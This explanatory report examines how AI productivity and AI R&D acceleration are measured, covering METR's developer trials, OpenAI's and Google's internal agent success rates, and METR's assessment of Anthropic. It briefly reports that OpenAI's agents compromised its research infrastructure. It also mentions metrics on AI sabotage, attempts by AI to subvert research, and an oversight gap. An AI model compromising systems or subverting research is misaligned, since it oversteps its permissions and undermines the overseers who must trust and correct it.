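Programmers took 19% longer to finish jobs with AI than without it, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

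Screen recordings showed part of the reason. With AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that the AI could add little. The result may therefore not hold for beginners or people starting a new project.

Today's agents are far better than the assistants in the trial, so the slowdown it found is out of date. The participants' mistaken beliefs about their speed are still relevant, because much of the evidence about AI at work comes from asking people how much faster they are. METR has since surveyed 349 technical workers on this question. A large sample averages out individual errors, but it can't remove an error that most people share. The same caution applies to a poll in which Anthropic staff reported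 twelvefold gains.

### People who won't work without AI

METR repeated the trial with newer tools, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models probably do speed developers up. Among programmers from the original trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR thinks both estimates understate the speedup.

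Some programmers declined to join the trial because they might have to work without AI. Others took part but held back the jobs on which they expected AI to help most. Suppose a programmer has ten jobs of equal length, and AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If she holds back four of the five that AI speeds up, the trial measures a saving of only 8%. This bias gets worse as AI improves, since people become less willing to give it up.

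Many programmers also now run several agents at once, so the time each job takes is a poorer measure of productivity than it was. Suppose a programmer has three jobs that would take two hours each if she did them one after another. With agents, she works on all three at once and finishes them in three hours. Each job takes 50% longer, but the total time falls from six hours to three.

METR is therefore changing the design and exploring alternatives, such as using AI to analyse transcripts of agents at work. Kirgis and colleagues avoided the problem of held-back jobs by giving agents the main questions of two papers that people had already written. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* calls this design a "shadow evaluation". But the researchers spent over a hundred hours reading the logs of a handful of runs, so the method is hard to use on hundreds of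 tasks.

### What agents do at OpenAI and Google

Companies have far more data than any trial, because their own staff use agents all day. OpenAI's research organisation published its first detailed success rates in September 2026 and updated them in November. The update shows success rising from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours, OpenAI estimates that success rose from 13% to 35% between March and October.

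The appendix to the September report explains some of the method. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether past tasks had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and data points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes could change the reported success rate a lot. If 30 of 100 tasks have no clear outcome and 32 of the other 70 succeed, the reported rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. Tasks with unclear outcomes are also probably the hardest for agents. OpenAI hasn't said how many tasks it excluded. It also changed its method in November, so the September and November figures don't form a single series.

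Success also varied widely by kind of work. The figures below, some OpenAI's own and others from its November report, come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Some cover broad categories and others cover single tasks, so they may overlap.

| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
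|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models and serve them to users | 25% |

AI does best on programming tests, yet the lowest rate here is for a kind of programming. A likely reason is that a company's code for serving models is large and unusual, and some of its faults appear only under heavy use. Benchmark tasks rarely have these features.

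Because success rates differ so widely between kinds of work, the average can rise even if the agents don't improve. Suppose researchers give agents only two kinds of work, monitoring (79% success) and serving code (25%). If monitoring grows from one-fifth of the tasks to three-fifths, the average success rate rises from 36% to 57%. This increase is nearly as large as the actual one on two-to-four-hour tasks.

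OpenAI's warning about changes in delegation therefore matters. The mix of work did change in 2026, partly for reasons unrelated to what agents could do. In July OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and its teams had to reorganise their work. Researchers also moved into safety work. Changes in delegation could shift the results in either direction, since people may give better agents harder jobs or learn which jobs to keep for themselves.

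Google published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn, but it covers only one period, so it can't show a trend. The model's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds that AI has automated some components of AI research, but that people remain involved and the whole process has not sped up significantly. OpenAI's September report says instead that agents seem to be speeding up research meaningfully.

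Both views can be right, because the companies may be at different stages or may set different standards for "significant". Each company also has a reason to prefer its own answer. OpenAI had set a public goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and announced that it had succeeded. Google's finding is part of a risk assessment, where evidence of rapid acceleration could lead to stricter safeguards.

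### Lines, commits and agent spending

A programmer's activity is easy to count because software records it automatically. Common measures are lines of code and commits (saved sets of changes). But an agent can write 500 lines where 50 would do or split one change into ten commits, and a good programmer may improve a system by deleting code.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

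A simple model shows how a large gain in coding can become a small gain in releases. If coding is a share *c* of the work behind a release, and AI makes only that part *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *c*) + *c*/*s*)

A rise of 180% means *s* = 2.8. The overall speed-up is then 1.3 if *c* is about 0.36, so the two results are consistent if coding is a little over a third of the work. The rest could be design, testing and discussion, which AI may not have sped up. The model is rough, because some of the extra code may also have been worthless, and 180% was the highest estimate for activity.

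OpenAI's figures for agent use have grown even faster than its figures for code. Between mid-August and October, the median member of its research organisation went from using over $600 of agent time a day to $2,400. At the 90th percentile, daily use rose from over $7,000 to $23,000. These amounts are based on the prices outside customers would pay, not on OpenAI's own costs.

The company also counts "agent-workdays", each equal to eight hours of an agent running. Infobae reports that researchers averaged 5.7 of these per calendar day in October, 11 times as many as in May. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how long agents run, not how much human work they replace. If a researcher runs four agents on the same problem for eight hours, that counts as four agent-workdays whether the researcher keeps the best answer or all four agents fail.

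The word "output" can be misleading. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports that output for the typical research employee rose 124-fold between December and August. The figure appears in a passage about usage, so "output" probably refers to the text that agents generated. Nothing in OpenAI's reports suggests that its researchers get 124 times as much done.

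Still, activity can be a useful clue when people have no reason to inflate it. Some OpenAI teams hold office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in a main channel for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. This suggests that agents now solve problems that used to interrupt other people's work, though OpenAI hasn't said how much time this saves.

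OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The staff clearly value the agents, but the trade was hypothetical. Some OpenAI researchers also complained that agents produce "AI slop" that needs close checking.

### How much of the work does AI do?

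Companies often announce the share of their code that AI writes. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

The same AI share of code can come with very different gains. Suppose a team used to write 1,000 lines a week. If it still produces 1,000 lines but an agent now writes 800 of them, the AI share is 80% and output hasn't changed. If people still write 1,000 lines and agents add 4,000, the share is again 80%, but output is five times as large. In the first case, the team may have saved a lot of time or almost none, depending on how long it spends instructing the agent and checking its work.

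Anthropic's newer index tries to cover research as a whole. By this measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Infobae explains that Claude leads a task if it can complete most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. All the work Anthropic measured had some supervision.

This is a better measure than a share of code, because it includes work other than programming and distinguishes leading a task from helping with it. But the cut-off can make change look more sudden than it is. Because a whole task may move into the "led" category once Claude does most of it, a small improvement on many tasks could raise the index a lot. Claude could also improve greatly at tasks it already leads without raising the index.

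Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The models may overrate work by similar models, or underestimate how much guidance a person gave outside the recorded conversation. The company could check this by having outside researchers rate a random sample of tasks without seeing the models' ratings. Until someone does, the rise from under 1% is stronger evidence than the exact figure of 26%, because no plausible rating error would make a flat trend look like such a large rise unless the ratings became much more lenient during those six months.

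### A gap of more than thirty times

In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared the companies' records with time horizons from tests. He calculated that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. Estimates based on tests were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. He concluded that the well-known charts are badly misleading about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

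The size of the gap depends partly on an extrapolation. Naam's figures imply test-based horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, but METR didn't measure these; they come from the rule of thumb that converts ECI points into hours. According to Naam, the longest 80% horizon on METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Using four hours instead would reduce the gaps to about 15 and 27 times. That probably understates them, since OpenAI and Google had stronger models by October, but it still leaves a large gap to explain.

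Much of the 33-fold gap may come from whose time is measured, since METR's outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. Naam acknowledges this problem and puts the difference at up to ten times, which could reduce the gap to about threefold. But this explanation works only if OpenAI's task lengths refer to its own experts, and the September report describes them only as estimates of how long "a human" would take. If they assume a skilled newcomer, as METR's estimates do, the correction does not apply.

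Success is also judged differently. A program usually decides whether an agent has passed a test, while at work a colleague has to accept the result. In a 2026 study, METR asked software maintainers to review agents' solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests, and found that they would have rejected about half. If a system passes 50% of tasks of a certain length and maintainers reject half of the passing solutions, its success rate falls to 25%. If the odds of success dropped similarly at other lengths, and the system's success rate declined with task length as gradually as Claude Opus 4.5's, its horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) would be nearly seven times shorter.

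A factor of five for expertise and a factor of seven for stricter marking would together produce a 35-fold gap. These factors may overlap, so the match with Naam's figure doesn't prove that they explain it. But a gap this large can appear even if METR measured its own tasks correctly.

Ambiguous requests matter especially because Naam uses an 80% success rate. If one request in ten is impossible or too vague to fulfil, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If one in five is, even a perfect agent can reach only 80%. A 50% success rate is much less sensitive to such requests. Naam raised OpenAI's figures to allow for them and for faulty tools, and says the size of this adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much.

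A comparison at a 50% success rate also gives a different picture of growth. OpenAI's published rates allow a rough calculation, which takes the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) and fits the same kind of curve that METR uses.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
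| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

At 80% success, the real-world horizon grew little, which agrees with Naam's claim that OpenAI's real-world horizon rose much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October. At 50% success, it doubled about every five months. The test-based horizon doubled about every 3.6 months, so the gap widened by a factor of only about 1.5 in seven months. The 80% values are less reliable because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the two ranges. Naam had OpenAI's chart, which covers more task lengths.

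One explanation for the difference is that the agents got better at long tasks while still failing on short ones for reasons a better model can't fix, such as a missing file or a vague request. Another is that researchers began to delegate harder tasks. OpenAI says its staff increasingly hand over longer and higher-level work. Sorting tasks by length adjusts for some of this change, but a two-hour task in October may still be harder than one in March. If so, the records understate how much the agents improved. Giving the October model a sample of the March tasks would show by how much.

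Naam is right that nobody should use a test-based horizon to decide what to hand over at work. Someone who needs an agent to succeed four times in five should give it tasks that take minutes, not hours, at least for work like OpenAI's and Google's. Naam's argument that progress is slow is weaker, since success on the longer tasks at OpenAI roughly doubled or more in seven months.

### Revenue and business adoption

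The evidence from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic comes from companies that build AI and employ people who are unusually good at using it. Revenue shows whether other people find the systems worth paying for. Customers have less reason than a developer to exaggerate what a model can do, and they stop paying if it doesn't help them. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to its chief financial officer.

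But revenue also depends on prices, marketing, competition and how much computing power a company has to sell. It can triple because three times as many people buy a product that hasn't changed. It can also fall while AI gets better, if a rival offers the same capability for less.

Adoption usually lags behind capability. A business has to test a system, connect it to its data, satisfy its lawyers and train its staff, which can easily take longer than the few months between model releases. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of firms with over $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms that reported any effect of AI on their earnings stayed at 37%. Firms in the survey may have been judging systems they chose a year or more earlier, so the flat earnings figure is weak evidence about 2026 models.

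## How can an observer tell acceleration from steady progress?

A claim that AI progress has accelerated needs evidence that the rate of progress rose by more than measurement error could explain. The most detailed evidence so far comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that persuaded METR, so outsiders have to judge the conclusion largely by the strength of the evidence that is public.

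### Looking for a bend in the line

A common method is to fit two straight lines that meet at a break date *τ*:

score = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *τ*)

The score rises by *b* points a year before the break and by *b* + *c* after it, so progress is (*b* + *c*)/*b* times as fast after the break. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports a break in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in April 2024. After that date the best score rose about 15 points a year, around 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

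The evidence is weaker because nobody named April 2024 in advance. Even if growth is steady, random errors make the line seem to bend more at some dates than at others, and a search will find the date with the largest bend. If a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, an analyst who tries it on ten independent dates has a 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40% chance of at least one. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower than 40% but still well above 5%. Statisticians therefore require a larger bend when the date comes from a search, roughly three standard errors instead of two.

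Checking the break against newer data is a better safeguard. Epoch AI found the break using models released up to December 2025. Its later estimate of 14 points a year since September 2024 includes models up to mid-2026, so the faster rate continued after the analysts had chosen the break date. A break produced by chance would probably have faded. The growing share of maths and coding tests in the index could still explain part of the acceleration.

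That later estimate doesn't show whether progress sped up again in late 2025, because a single straight line gives only one rate for the whole period. A steady 14 points a year fits the estimate, but so does 10 points a year until October 2025 and 20 afterwards, which averages 13.8.

### Few models and noisy scores

The ECI's intervals for recent models imply a standard error of about two points per score. Suppose a developer releases a model every three months, and each score has an independent error of that size. The uncertainty in the rate of progress then depends heavily on how long we watch:

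| Period | Models | 95% margin on the yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 | ±11 points |
| 1 year | 5 | ±5 points |
| 2 years | 9 | ±2 points |
| 3 years | 13 | ±1.2 points |

After a year, an observer could easily see that progress had doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, but not that it had risen from 14 to 18. After six months, even the doubling would be hard to tell from noise. Claims that progress has sped up "in the last few months" are therefore nearly always too early, even when they turn out to be right.

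Doubling times have the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has reported that the doubling time for the length of cybersecurity tasks AI can complete is getting shorter. But a doubling time can seem to have shortened or not depending on one uncertain measurement, as with Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. Successive estimates also reuse most of the same data, so several shorter doubling times in a row may all come from one or two strong models.

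A real acceleration can also be temporary. Developers can increase spending on a new kind of training very quickly at first because they start from almost nothing. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the fast growth in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of compute spending.

### When one developer catches up

The best score in the world can start rising faster without any developer speeding up. Suppose developer A's best model scores 130 and gains 10 points a year, while developer B's scores 110 and gains 20. Both reach 150 after two years. Until then the best score rises 10 points a year, and afterwards it rises 20. Users then get faster progress, even though neither developer's research has become more productive.

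Something similar has happened to revenue. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing threefold to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the total's growth rate moved towards Anthropic's.

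A developer that has fallen behind can also speed up by adopting methods its rivals already use, while the best score across all developers rises no faster than before. A study of a single company, such as METR's, has to account for this possibility.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

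According to METR's summary, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks, and figures for the compute it used in each kind of training. It also provided headcount, records of which staff had produced which improvements, and the history of its efficiency gains. METR saw how much code the company wrote, how much it spent on running agents, and what each team said about its own productivity. METR held about 15 interviews on a wide range of topics, but not the most sensitive ones. Anthropic refused to share information in a few cases.

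In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR gave the company a report of about 100 pages. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it.

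Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies speed up too. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public with METR's conclusion and without most of the reasons for it.

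### From 1.9 times to "about twice"

The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's plainer version, that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

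| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |

The 95% interval covers only random error, assuming the chosen method is right. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the method, for example by using other benchmarks or leaving out certain models. According to 80,000 Hours, almost every version came out at around twice as fast, so 1.1 is an extreme value.

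METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic may have been catching up, in which case 1.4 is closer to the whole field's speed-up. Or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the tests, which would make their scores a poor basis for comparison. The public evidence doesn't show which is right. METR's overall judgment is about Anthropic alone, so a figure of 1.4 for the whole field wouldn't contradict it.

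The result also depends on models the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace.

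Including unreleased models makes sense because the question is how fast Anthropic's research is moving, but every model then has to be dated the same way. If older models were dated by their release and the newest by the end of their training, three months before release, a year's progress would seem to take nine months, and the rate would look a third faster than it was.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the jump at Mythos explains much of the result. Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. Allowing for this, he estimates that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. (His figure matches METR's for all developers by coincidence.)

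Later data should show whether Ord is right. If Anthropic kept to its old pace apart from one jump, it would have made 1.9 years' worth of progress in the first year and 1.0 in the second. The average would fall to 1.45 times the old rate by October 2027, whereas a lasting acceleration would keep it near 1.9. Adding models finished after Mythos raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, which is slight evidence against Ord's view, because after a single jump the estimate should have stopped rising by then. But there are only a few such models, and some of them may also have come from larger training runs.

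Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic had left in. This explains why Ord's objection did not persuade METR, but it gives outsiders nothing to check. The economist Karthik Tadepalli did a partial check with public data. According to 80,000 Hours, he expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it.

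The AECI consists of tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, so it may exaggerate the gain in ordinary work. Infobae also reports that METR warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case normal progress afterwards would look like a speed-up.

### Ruling out compute

To find the cause of the acceleration, METR first looked at training compute, the most obvious explanation other than AI. Anthropic was certainly using more compute, but steady growth in compute produces steady progress, so compute could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up. METR had figures for training compute in many areas and says it is confident that this growth did not speed up.

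Ord's objection shows why the length of the period matters. A company might increase compute fourfold each year, or sixteenfold every second year. The long-term trend is the same, but in the second case two years' growth falls in a single year. METR could therefore be right that compute scaling had not sped up over the longer term, and one large training run could still have raised the scores in the year METR measured.

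Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could also have made Anthropic faster. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, these other causes could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, based on ruling out other causes and on evidence that Anthropic redacted, but it calls this judgment very uncertain.

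The 80% applies to the increase in speed, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the company is moving at 2.0 times its old rate, the increase is 1.0, and AI accounts for 0.8 of that. Without AI, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old rate, so AI makes its current research about 1.7 times as fast (2.0/1.2).

80,000 Hours also points to the timing, since the acceleration seems to begin in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. But if other causes were important in late 2025, as METR believes, the starting date isn't good evidence that AI was responsible.

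Observers also struggle to separate the effect of better models from the effect of higher spending. Agents need compute, so a company that buys ten times as much agent time may get more research done even if its models haven't improved. METR had data on this spending, but the figures aren't published, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 80% came from better models and how much from running more of them. This matters for forecasting because a speed-up that depends on rapidly rising spending will fade when the spending stops rising.

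### The twelvefold poll

In October, Anthropic staff who answered informal Slack polls estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because faster individuals don't necessarily make a faster company.

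Anthropic's earlier surveys had drawn similar criticism. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little information about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are known to answer such questions badly. In METR's own trial, for example, programmers whom AI had slowed down believed it had sped them up.

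It also isn't clear what respondents mean by such a number. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, the claim means that AI help is worth as much to Anthropic as having its technical staff do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour without AI. The author considered a gain that large very unlikely. The amount of code written is no better a guide. Anthropic's engineers wrote eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

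Even so, a large gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company, and may be necessary for it, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

Cotra argues that a model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so the growth rates of the two add up. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while compute still contributes one, methods have to contribute three, three times their old pace. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

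Researchers need compute for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two matter equally,

research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

If the compute for experiments stays fixed, doubling research output takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that AI would now have to multiply researchers' labour by about ten.

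That is close to the twelvefold figure from the polls, but the match depends on assuming that labour and experiments matter equally. Tripling research output would take about 5 times the labour if labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, and 39 times if the exponent were 0.3. A poll result of twelve is therefore compatible with a doubling of progress, but the calculation can't show that the staff were right. They would probably have reported a large number whether the true gain was threefold or twelvefold.

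Outsiders' expectations are more informative than the poll. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People who expected a small effect before they saw the confidential data are less likely to have mistakenly seen an acceleration in it.

### Have discoveries sped up?

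Another approach is to count what AI helps people discover. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR published *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, which examines public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models have raised the rate. Such records have some advantages over benchmarks, since they go back to before AI was useful, which provides a baseline, and they aren't limited to a fixed set of questions.

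Steady progress in AI can produce a burst of discoveries. Suppose mathematicians list 1,000 open problems, all with a difficulty of about 170 on the ECI scale, and success rises with capability as steeply as it does on the ARC-AGI puzzles. A model scoring 150 would solve about 14 of them, one scoring 160 about 106, and one scoring 170 about 500. Capability rises by ten points each time, but the number solved rises more than sevenfold and then nearly fivefold.

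The publication date is also often not the discovery date. OpenAI released over 700 proofs at once in October 2026, which would appear as a spike in a monthly count. In cybersecurity, the number of flaws found depends on how hard people look. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, but those flaws already existed, and a large search with an older model might have found some of them.

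Discoveries can also suggest acceleration when test scores don't. METR notes that AI's scores on maths tests have not started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve famous problems that defeated mathematicians for decades. The tests may no longer measure what has changed, or steady progress may have reached the level of those problems. An observer can't tell these explanations apart by counting discoveries alone.

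### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", and the company plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by the time it reaches it. According to Cotra, to meet the threshold, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI rather than to compute or other inputs.

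| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic said |
|---|---|
| August, public risk report | Research is significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast |
| August, private version | Best estimate just under two, possibly over |
| Early November, share prospectus | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November, Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met it, though that is uncertain |
| 10 November, amended prospectus | It has met the threshold |

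The August report compared the pace of research with what it would be without AI (Benzinga, 2026), whereas the threshold compares it with the company's own past pace. METR's central guesses put Anthropic at 2.0 times its own past pace but only about 1.7 times the pace without AI, so a company could answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other in the same month. Anthropic also said in August that it had become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests were becoming saturated.

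*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of that report. In private, Anthropic thought its estimate of just under two was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators.

METR has the better case. The estimate of 1.97 is below two, but the errors in the AECI estimate are too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. The public statement was technically defensible but misleading. KSL reports METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already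 crossed the threshold. Because acceleration is so hard to measure, it would make more sense to trigger precautions when two is within the plausible range than to wait until the best estimate passes it.

The November statements can both be true. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the system card is about one model, while the amended prospectus is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. The company based its decision on future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. Anthropic now accepts that it has reached its threshold, but this doesn't independently confirm METR's measurement of the past year. McCandlish promised on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

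Anthropic's decisions will also affect the measurements. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which quotes the announcement, adds that Anthropic now bars any new model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety.

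If the delay makes a year's progress take 58 weeks instead of 52, a rate of progress 1.9 times the old one falls to 1.9 × 52/58 = 1.7 times. Someone who sees only the scores might conclude in 2027 that AI had become less useful to Anthropic's researchers, or that Ord had been right about a one-off jump. To avoid that mistake, they would need to know when each training run began and how long the company had deliberately waited.

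## Which metrics should be tracked, and who can supply them?

Many numbers about AI progress, such as Anthropic's scores after its delay, mean little without a second number to compare them with, and often only the developer has that number.

### What makes a metric worth tracking

A good metric answers a specific question stated in advance. For example, "How soon can a small company match today's best model?" calls for tracking the cost of reaching a fixed score, whereas "How good is AI?" has no measurable answer. A good metric also stays comparable from year to year, leaves room above the best current score, is hard to game, has an error range and lets outsiders check it.

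No metric does all of this, partly because the requirements conflict. A fixed set of tasks makes it easy to compare results from different years, but eventually scores get close to the maximum and can't show much further improvement. Private questions are hard to train on, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes. An observer therefore needs several metrics with different weaknesses.

It is easy to miss that two figures use different units. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026. The October figure was 5.7 per researcher per calendar day. If people work five days in seven, that equals about 8.0 per working day (5.7 × 7/5), so agent use rose to about 2.6 times its August level. Comparing the two figures without converting them would give a rise of only about 80%.

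### Three published lists

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, in four groups, for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and what follows from it. The last column below roughly summarizes what companies had made public by late 2026.

| Group | Metrics | Public so far |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Scores on AI research tasks; comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams; tests of whether monitoring catches sabotage; tests for unwanted behaviour; compute needed for a fixed result | Task scores and behaviour tests regularly, some human comparisons |
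| Survey | Staff views of their own productivity; AI's part in major decisions | Some staff views |
| Operational | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work; attempts by AI to subvert research | Individual incidents, without regular counts |
| Organisational | Number and performance of researchers; division of compute; capital share; what AI may do without approval | Fragments |

Companies publish the most about how their models perform in tests and the least about how people supervise them. Chan and colleagues give supervision equal weight and define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Agents can widen this gap by producing work faster than people can review it.

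One way to track the gap is to count defects in AI's work. Suppose 2% of the AI-written changes that a person has reviewed contain a serious defect, compared with 6% of unreviewed ones. If the unreviewed share rises from one-fifth to three-fifths, the overall defect rate rises from 2.8% to 4.4%, even though the AI has not become worse. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to report defects separately for each level of review.

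OpenAI has released one piece of information about how it divides its compute. In August 2026 it restricted work on Astra after tests suggested that the model might have advanced cyber capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by about 59% the following week. The allocation to other models rose by about 17%, which offset most of the fall. If "most" means between half and all, these changes imply that Astra-class models had between 22% and 37% of the chips beforehand. The figures don't show how much compute ran research agents, which would be more useful for measuring automation.

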